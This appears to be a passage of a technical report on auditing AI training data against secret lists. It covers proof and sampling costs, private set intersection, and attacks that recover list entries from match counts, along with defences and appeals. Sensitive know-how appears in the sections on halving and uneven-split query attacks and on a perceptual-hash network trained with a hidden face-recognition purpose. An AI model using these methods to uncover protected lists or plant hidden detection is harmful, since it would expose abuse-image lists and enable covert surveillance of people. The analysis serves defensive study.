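Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect that folding, a way of combining many repetitions of the same calculation into one proof, would cut the cost of proving training at least tenfold, but they have not implemented it. If the audit benefited equally, it would still cost $55 million. For text, *zkLLMPoT* takes at least 41 seconds to prove one pass over 512 tokens through a model with over a billion parameters. At that speed, the whole corpus would take 60,000 machine-years and cost $680 million at the same hourly price.

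Most of this cost comes from the neural network. A proof about exact matches doesn't need one and could use a sorted hash tree instead. Building a tree over 5.5 billion fingerprints takes about 11 billion hashes. At an assumed rate of 10,000 proven hashes a second per machine, the tree would cost about $400 and the proofs for all 3.2 million list entries another $8. Covering the text would cost $1.7 million, or a hundredth of that with the two-zeros rule. But the developer would have to see the list, and the proof would not show that the fingerprints came from real files.

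Proving the training takes even longer. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per iteration, proving 100,000 iterations one after another would take 25,000 hours, or about 2.9 years, for a network with only ten million parameters. Each iteration covers 16 images, so those 2.9 years would cover 1.6 million. One pass over all 5.5 billion images would take about 9,800 years.

Proofs have become much faster, but the speedup is hard to measure because each system proves something different. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculated in 2024 that their proof of a training step on one image was at least 95 times faster than systems from 2020 to 2022 would have been. Their fastest setting proved roughly 20 million multiplications a second, assuming that a training step takes three times the 300 million multiplications in one pass through their network. By October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* was proving about 14 billion a second,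 some 700 times as many.

That comparison overstates the newer system's advantage. The newer system used different hardware, and its figure covers only the main operations and leaves out the backward pass. Language models also consist largely of matrix multiplications, which take unusually little computation to prove. Design can also matter more than the year, since *zkDL* was much faster in 2023 than Kaizen was a year later. Even if the whole 700-fold gain carried over to the image audit, the audit would cost about $800,000.

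### Checking a random sample

An auditor can save most of this money by checking only some of the records. If a fraction f of the records are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

LAION-5B had 2,236 known bad links among 5.85 billion, so the fraction of bad links, f, was about 0.00000038. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of about 7.8 million records, which would cost about $780,000 to check at ten cents each. One hit would prove that the dataset was not clean, but the other 2,235 links would probably still be unknown. Finding no hits would be only weak reassurance, since a sample this size from a dataset with 2,000 bad links would miss them all about 7% of the time.

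Sampling works much better for widespread problems. If 1% of a dataset came from a pirate site, checking 299 random records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one record from that site, for about $30. The same chance of finding abuse material in NudeNet, where about one image in a thousand was known or suspected to be such material, would have required checking about 3,100 images.

To have a 95% chance of finding one particular forbidden image, an auditor must check 95% of the dataset, which brings the cost back to more than $500 million. The auditor therefore can't certify from a small sample that an item is absent.

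The number of checks also depends on whether the auditor samples documents or positions in the text. Suppose a developer trained on a pirated library of 200,000 novels, in a corpus of 20 billion documents. The novels are one document in 100,000, so the auditor would need to check about 300,000 random documents to be likely to find one. But the novels contain 20 billion tokens, or about 0.08% of the text, so checking the passages around about 3,600 random positions would be enough. Finding one particular novel this way would take about 700 million passages.

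More precise estimates also cost more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used sampling to prove where an item ranked in a film recommender. Estimating its rank to within 5% took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Narrowing that to 1% took 14,979 samples, about 25 times as many, and cost $10.59.

These calculations assume that the check detects every bad record in the sample. If it misses half of them, the auditor needs about twice as many samples. The developer must also commit to the dataset before it can know which records the auditor will pick.

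### Reusing earlier work

A developer should hash its files once and keep the hashes. LAION received five batches of hashes between February and April 2024 and compared each with the hashes it had computed the year before. An MD5 and a SHA-1 hash together take 36 bytes, so hashes of the whole dataset fit in about 210 GB, whereas the images would fill hundreds of terabytes. LAION could therefore easily repeat the check when the IWF sent a broader list a month after its first one, and it found seven more matches.

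The parties can reuse masked values too. *隐语 Unbalanced PSI Benchmark 白皮书*, by halosecret00, describes a check of 20 million items against 2 billion using SecretFlow, an open-source toolkit for private computation. The side with the larger set masks its items in advance and sends 12 bytes per item to the other side, which stores them for reuse. The check itself then takes ten to twenty minutes. An ordinary Diffie-Hellman protocol took 79 minutes on 64 processor cores.

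For the image set, the developer would send a hotline 66 GB once, then mask and send only the images it collected later. When the IWF added entries to its list, as it did with 317,101 in 2025, the hotline would need the developer's help with masking only for the new entries. But the developer would have to keep using the same key, so a theft of the key would do more damage.

The repeated-check protocol from Chielle and Maniatakos suits updates much smaller than a year's additions to the IWF's list. It sends 10.6 MiB for every 64 items, so checking those additions would require sending about 55 GB, nearly as much as the entire masked dataset.

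Diffie-Hellman protocols usually send less data but compute more, as SecretFlow's *Private Set Intersection(PSI)* notes. For the text corpus, sending 12 bytes per sequence would cost about $26,000, and masking the sequences at 20,000 a second per core would cost another $13,000. The total of about $39,000 is close to the $35,000 for Ling and colleagues' protocol, but the developer could reuse the masked values.

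Another way to save money is to run a cheap filter first and use the expensive method only on what it selects. LAION removed 176 million records from its stricter version, mostly by deleting those with an "unsafe" score above 0.45. Auditing only the removed records at ten cents each would cost about $18 million instead of $550 million.

The audit then misses any match that the filter skips. LAION says that most matches scored above 0.99 and that the lowest score was 0.95. But according to its own log, Thiel sent hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95. A filter set at 0.95 would have skipped them. A dishonest developer could also invent low scores. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that it had run the classifier correctly on every image, and the neural network would again account for most of the computation.

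### Who pays

The cost to a small list holder depends on its role in the protocol. If a hotline holds the key for an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), it has to mask every item in the developer's dataset. For 5.5 billion images, this takes one processor core about 76 hours, and the hotline sends back 176 GB. Together, the computation and data transfer cost about $20. A publisher doing the same for the text corpus would pay about $82,000 per developer, far more than most novelists could afford.

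If the developer holds the key instead, as in the SecretFlow benchmark, the developer does nearly all the computing. The hotline sends about 100 MB to have its 3.2 million fingerprints masked, and a laptop could do the hotline's share of the computing. But the hotline then learns the matches. According to halosecret00, giving the result to the side with the larger set would double the time for the last stage.

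Zero-knowledge proofs and training logs also put most of the cost on the developer. Liu and Sharma do this deliberately, because readers of a research paper can rarely afford to repeat the training. If their software's overhead of up to 19% also applied to a $10 million run, it would add as much as $1.9 million, though proving every step would cost far more.

Human review may be a hotline's largest cost. Amazon's 2025 scans produced 1,093,671 false matches. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 18,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $30 an hour, this would cost almost $550,000, roughly 2,000 times the cost of exact PSI on the image set. The developer could pay for the reviewers, but in many countries only a few organisations may lawfully look at the pictures.

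## What the answers reveal and who controls the list

A private check hides everything except its answer, but the answer alone can reveal much of the list. Suppose a group of publishers keeps a secret list of the books it plans to sue over, and lets developers compare their own books with it by ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. A developer could enter the ISBNs of all 20 million books in a large library's catalogue, whether or not it has trained on them. Private set intersection (PSI) would return exactly the ones on the list, at a cost of less than a dollar at the prices in the previous section.

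The protocol would have worked as intended, and an honest go-between would have given the same answer. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of leak comes from the function the parties chose to compute, not from a flaw in the protocol.

Files that don't match also reveal something, since an offender who checks abuse images learns which ones companies won't detect.

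### Who gets the answer, and in how much detail

Letting only the list holder learn the matches prevents the developer from testing guesses about the list, but the list holder can still test guesses about the dataset. Goel and colleagues give the example of messaging apps, which can use PSI to find out which of a new user's contacts already have accounts. The app's owner could add every possible number in the user's area code, at most ten million, to its own set. It would then learn which of those numbers are in the user's address book, including those of people who have never used the app. A publisher could similarly add its competitors' books to its list to find out which of them a developer had collected.

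Releasing only a count makes guessing slower but doesn't prevent it. If a developer adds one file and the count goes from 17 to 18, that file is on the list.

A threshold doesn't prevent this either. Suppose the check reports only whether there are more than ten matches, and a developer with a million files gets a yes. The developer can put the files in a fixed order and run the check on the first half, then on a larger or smaller part depending on the answer, until it finds the file at which the answer changes from no to yes. This takes about 20 more runs. That file must be on the list, and so must exactly ten of the files before it. The developer can then test any other file by adding it to the files before that point, because the answer will be yes only if the added file is on the list.

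Another part of the system may reveal what the threshold hides. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk found such a problem in Apple's plan, which was supposed to reveal nothing about accounts with 30 or fewer matches. It arises if the photos are stored with convergent encryption, which derives each file's key from the file itself. Two people who store the same picture then have identical encrypted files, which saves space. But anyone who has a listed picture and can see the stored files can encrypt the picture and look for accounts that contain the result, even if an account has only one match.

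An earlier section suggested that a publisher could learn how many words of its catalogue are in a dataset without learning which titles they come from. If the catalogue is small, the total may identify the titles anyway. Suppose a publisher has four novels of 61,000, 84,000, 97,000 and 123,000 words, and learns that the dataset contains two of them, totalling 181,000 words. Those two must be the 84,000-word and 97,000-word novels, because no other pair adds up to that total.

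### Recovering items from counts

An attacker who gets only counts can do better than testing one file at a time. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, were the first to study how much these counts reveal. Their method repeatedly splits a set in two, and Raguso and colleagues illustrate it with six items, of which items 1 and 2 are on the other party's list:

1. The attacker enters all six and gets a count of 2.
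2. It enters items 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2 again. Items 4, 5 and 6 must therefore have no matches.
3. It enters items 1 and 2 and gets 2. Both are on the list, and item 3 is not.

Three runs show which of the six items match. The method reduces the number of runs much more when matches are rare, as they usually are in a search for forbidden files. If one file in a million is on the list, the attacker can find it with about 21 counts. For a collection like LAION-5B, with 2,236 known bad links among 5.85 billion, the search would take roughly 50,000 counts instead of billions. Raguso and colleagues found that the method needs the most runs when about half the items match.

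An attacker who can make only a few queries can sometimes learn more by splitting a set unevenly than by halving it. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) gives the example of an attacker with two queries and eight people, three of whom are in the other party's set. The first query reveals that there are three matches. If the attacker then tests four people, it settles 0.57 people's status on average, because most of the time the result is mixed and settles nobody's. Testing two people raises the average to 0.93. Testing one always settles exactly one person's status, so the simplest attack is the best when there are only two queries. With more queries, the best split depends on the numbers of people, matches and remaining queries, and Jiang and colleagues' software calculates it in advance.

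### Published experiments

Guo and colleagues tried their attacks in three realistic scenarios and identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's set on average. One scenario was COVID-19 contact tracing, in which phones exchange random codes. In 135 runs of the protocol, their better attack found 25.9 codes belonging to infected patients, 1.5 times as many as their basic one.

The better attack first tests the items most likely to match. Someone attacking a hotline's list could do the same by starting with images from websites where earlier matches were found.

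Jiang and colleagues also tested a method that accepts some mistakes. It stops testing a group once an estimated 90% or more, or 10% or less, of the group's files match, then gives every file in the group the same verdict. When they raised the number of runs from 20 to 50, the reported share of listed files correctly identified rose from 8% to 17%, and the share of unlisted files rose from 27% to 83%. About 6% of the method's verdicts were wrong. For a protected list, the rate for unlisted files may matter more, since it shows how quickly someone could learn which files would escape detection.

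Some protocols reveal so much that an attacker needs only one run. Raguso and colleagues examined a protocol from Meta that matches people's records by several identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. To save computation, it gives one party a coded copy of both sides' records, in which equal values have equal codes. The codes hide the values but keep the order of those within that party's own records. An attacker in that position can put all its guesses into one long record, use their order to match each code to a guess, and then recognise those values in the other side's records. It learns whether an email address and a phone number are both there and whether they belong to the same person.

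A very long record would look suspicious, so the researchers found a version of the attack that adds only two values to each ordinary record. In simulations where the other party held 10,000 records, all their one-run attacks took less than a second of computing. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak and said no production system currently uses the protocol. But a list of people who want their data deleted might well contain several identifiers for each person, so anyone building such a list would need to avoid this design.

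### The price of each defence

**Query limits.** Jiang and colleagues mention a database that allows 15 queries a day. At that rate, an attacker could complete the 135 runs in Guo and colleagues' experiment in nine days. A limit on the total number of runs would be safer. Raguso and colleagues recommend basing it on a mathematical proof of how many queries any attack would need, rather than on the best attack known today, since attacks improve. They also note that an attacker can register under several names. A list holder can make this harder by verifying users' identities, but then small developers and independent researchers may struggle to get access.

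Training sets are too large for SecureDNA's limit on the number of items. It would be more practical to let a developer enter any number of files, but only once for each version of the list.

**Committed inputs.** A developer that must use the same committed dataset every time can't add or remove a file to see whether the count changes. PICS, a system by Goel and colleagues that uses committed sets, sends 1.57 to 2.04 times as much data as the same protocol without commitments and takes 1.22 to 1.98 times as long. That overhead is reasonable, but a developer could still commit to a library catalogue, so an auditor would have to check that the entries came from real training files.

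PICS still lets the party that doesn't receive the matches leave items out. If a developer reported the number of matches to a hotline after every run, the hotline could leave out one entry at a time and work out which ones were in the dataset. The halving attack also works, because it only uses subsets of the original set.

**Noise.** The party that releases a count can add a random number to it. Differential privacy is a way of calculating how much noise is enough. It limits how much adding or removing one item can change the probability of any answer, and a number called ε sets the limit. With ε = 1, one item can change the probability by a factor of at most about 2.7. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the scale of the noise, which is also the average size of the error, was

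(number of answers) / ε

For 30 answers with a total ε of 1, each count would be off by 30 on average. If the true count were 2,236, that error would be small enough for a hotline estimating how common abuse images are. But a developer couldn't rely on the count to tell whether its dataset contained any, because a true count of zero might be reported as 25.

Using less noise makes the answers more useful but lets an attacker average it away. Suppose each answer is off by 3 on average, no matter how many times the attacker asks. If the attacker ran the check 400 times with a certain file and 400 times without it, the difference between the two averages would typically be within about 0.3 of the truth, close enough to show whether the file had raised the count by one. Jiang and colleagues saw this effect when they tested noisy counts on shopping data from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace.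 The noise made the attack less efficient, but after enough queries the attack's error rate began to fall again.

**Delays and batches.** A developer that checks the same dataset in April and May and gets one new match can tell that the hotline added that image in between, and an offender could learn the same about his own pictures. The hotline could make the timing less precise by updating the list used for checks only a few times a year, but then newly identified images would stay in datasets for longer. It could also combine several developers' counts and release only the total, which hides each developer's count unless the others pool theirs and subtract them from the total. Neither delays nor batches would suit a service that has to check an upload while the user waits.

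If a list holder changes the key of its oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a key stolen earlier won't work on the new masked list, and nobody can link the new masked values to the old ones. Masking 3.2 million entries again would take one processor core less than three minutes, but a developer that had stored masked values for billions of images would have to replace them all. Anything people have already learned from the answers remains true after the key changes, because the same items are still on the list.

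None of these defences works well when a developer needs to know exactly which files to delete, because the check has to reveal which files match. The list holder can then only control who runs the check, how often, and on what data. Revealing matches is most worrying for lists of books or genetic sequences, because their entries are easy to guess.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

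The better a list holder hides its list, the harder it is for others to check whether everything on it belongs there. A hotline might add an image by mistake, or a government might press it to add pictures of a protest. Canetti and colleagues note that critics of Apple's plan mostly accepted its security proofs but objected that the system placed too much trust in Apple's staff and gave users no way to detect abuse.

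There are still good reasons for secrecy. The messaging app Signal publishes nearly all of its code but not its spam filter. Its developers wrote that if they published the filter, "spammers would just read it and adjust their tactics". *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that there is a legitimate case for both secrecy and openness. It also argues that a blocking system whose decisions can't be contested is vulnerable to undetected errors, breaches of trust and inconsistent rules.

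How much secrecy is justified depends on the list. A publisher may have tactical reasons for hiding the titles it plans to sue over, but unlike a hotline's hashes or a list of dangerous mutations, those titles would do the public little harm if they leaked. A list holder should therefore work out which entries need to be secret before building an elaborate private protocol.

### Proving where a list came from

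Thomas and colleagues, who work at Google, propose a middle course for checks on people's phones. Applied to training data, it would have four steps:

1. A hotline that identifies an image signs its entry, so that others can later check who added it.
2. Whoever runs the check puts all the entries in a hash tree and publishes the root.
3. When one of the developer's files matches, the developer receives the signature and the entry's path in the tree. These show who added the entry and that it is part of the same list everyone else uses.
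4. If the developer thinks the entry is wrong, it can show the file and the proof to somebody it trusts.

Any member of the public, including a judge or a journalist, could carry out the last step, checking the proof, using only published information. Thomas and colleagues also want auditors with full access to the secret list's entries and the original material, but leave open who they should be.

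The assumption that the people who compile a list might cheat but don't want to get caught seems more reasonable for training data than for phones. A phone has a few thousand private photos, so a political cartoon could stay on a list for years without matching anything. A developer with 5.5 billion public images probably has a copy of any widely published cartoon and would find the entry on the first run. It could then publish the cartoon along with the proof.

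But this works only if the developer learns which items matched. If only the hotline learns that, the list is harder to uncover by guessing, but developers can't discover wrong entries. It also works much better for cartoons than for disputed abuse images, which nobody may lawfully show to a journalist.

Thomas and colleagues use cryptographic hashes to keep attackers from constructing false matches, but these hashes miss altered copies. Perceptual hashes can catch such copies, but their matches would be harder to contest because the developer's file might differ from the one on the list. The developer could show that its picture was harmless, but not whether the false match came from an error in the list or from the hash.

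*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three further checks. Outside groups can certify that they approve of the list, its holder can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on it, and users eventually find out if one of their pictures was a false match. For example, a child-protection charity and a civil-liberties group might both certify a list, and a newspaper could ask for proof that its photographs of a protest weren't on it.

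If a hotline gave anyone who asked proof that a picture is not on the list, it would create another leak, because a refusal would reveal that the picture is on it. The hotline could accept requests only for pictures that had already appeared in a newspaper, or only from people willing to identify themselves.

Goel and colleagues say PICS could let someone who has asked for their data to be deleted check that their name is in the committed list. This would expose a list holder that quietly dropped requests, but not a company that ignored the matches.

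All these proofs concern where an entry came from and whether it is on the list. Somebody still has to look at the picture and judge whether it is illegal. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't settle whether to trust a list or the software that uses it. Two certifying groups are better than one only if they are independent. If a law openly required hotlines to add political material, the signatures on those entries would still be valid.

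### A matching model with a hidden purpose

If the matching software is a neural network, even an honest audit of every picture on the list may not reveal everything the software detects. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, built a network that finds copies of listed images but also secretly recognises one person's face.

The researchers started from the design that won a Facebook competition for detecting copied images. The design turns each picture into 256 numbers, and two pictures match if their numbers are close enough. They trained it both to give edited copies of the same picture similar numbers, as an ordinary perceptual hash does, and to recognise new photographs of the target in any setting.

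The network identified the target 67% of the time and still detected illegal images just as well. It did not react to faces in general or recognise other people, so testing it on ordinary portraits would not have revealed its second purpose. The attacker can switch that purpose on by adding a single picture that looks like the other illegal ones on the list. An auditor who examined the picture would see nothing wrong, because only the network links it to the target's face.

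In Jain and colleagues' scenario, a government agency supplies the network, has some influence over the list and receives the matching pictures. They were writing about phones, but the same agency could use a check of scraped datasets to find photographs of a dissident and the websites they came from. If the developer saw the matches first, it might notice that the same harmless face kept appearing. It would be much less likely to notice if the check produced a million false matches, as Amazon's did.

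A list holder and a developer could reduce the risk by using a simpler hash such as PDQ, which follows published steps and contains no trained network. They could also require every match to pass a second test by unrelated software, as Apple planned. A photograph of the target at a conference looks nothing like the picture added to the list, so an ordinary perceptual hash would probably reject the match.

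### After a match

A developer can delete matching files automatically, but someone should look at a matching picture before the developer reports a person or website to the police. Jain and colleagues note that storing and sharing such images is a crime in many countries, so the reviewer usually can't be one of the developer's engineers.

The developer could instead send the web address to a hotline whose staff can legally view the image, but this fails if the page is no longer online. Developers and hotlines should therefore agree before the scan on how to transfer files securely, who may keep them and for how long.

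Deleting the file also destroys the evidence someone would need to contest the match. The developer should keep a record of the web address, the time, the list version, the hash and threshold used, and any signature on the list entry. The developer has to protect perceptual hashes in this record nearly as well as the pictures themselves.

If a hotline lists a photographer's lawful picture by mistake, every company that uses the list may block it. An appeal should go to someone other than the person who graded the picture. If it succeeds, the hotline should correct the list and tell everyone who has used the earlier version. The photographer can't appeal without knowing about the match, and a developer that scraped the picture may not know who took it, but it could at least notify the website it came from. In a copyright case, the developer might appeal simply by showing a licence, and it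 should be able to do so before a publisher treats the match as evidence of copying.

Data-protection law adds duties if the entries are about identifiable people, as with faces or deletion requests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, says in its guidance that PSI can help organisations share no more personal information than they need. It also warns that parties may enter invented data or identify people by repeating the check. It recommends setting query limits in the data-sharing agreement, checking the inputs, having them independently audited, and considering differential privacy. Organisations that bring in a third party to run the check should record in their impact assessment whether this reduces or increases the risk.

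The ICO also advises choosing a minimum number of matches and suggests that the software could stop automatically if there are fewer. This makes sense for the ICO's example, in which two health organisations want to know how many people with certain conditions are unvaccinated. But a minimum would defeat the purpose of a search for one person's face or one abuse image, so organisations running those searches would have to rely more on the ICO's other safeguards.
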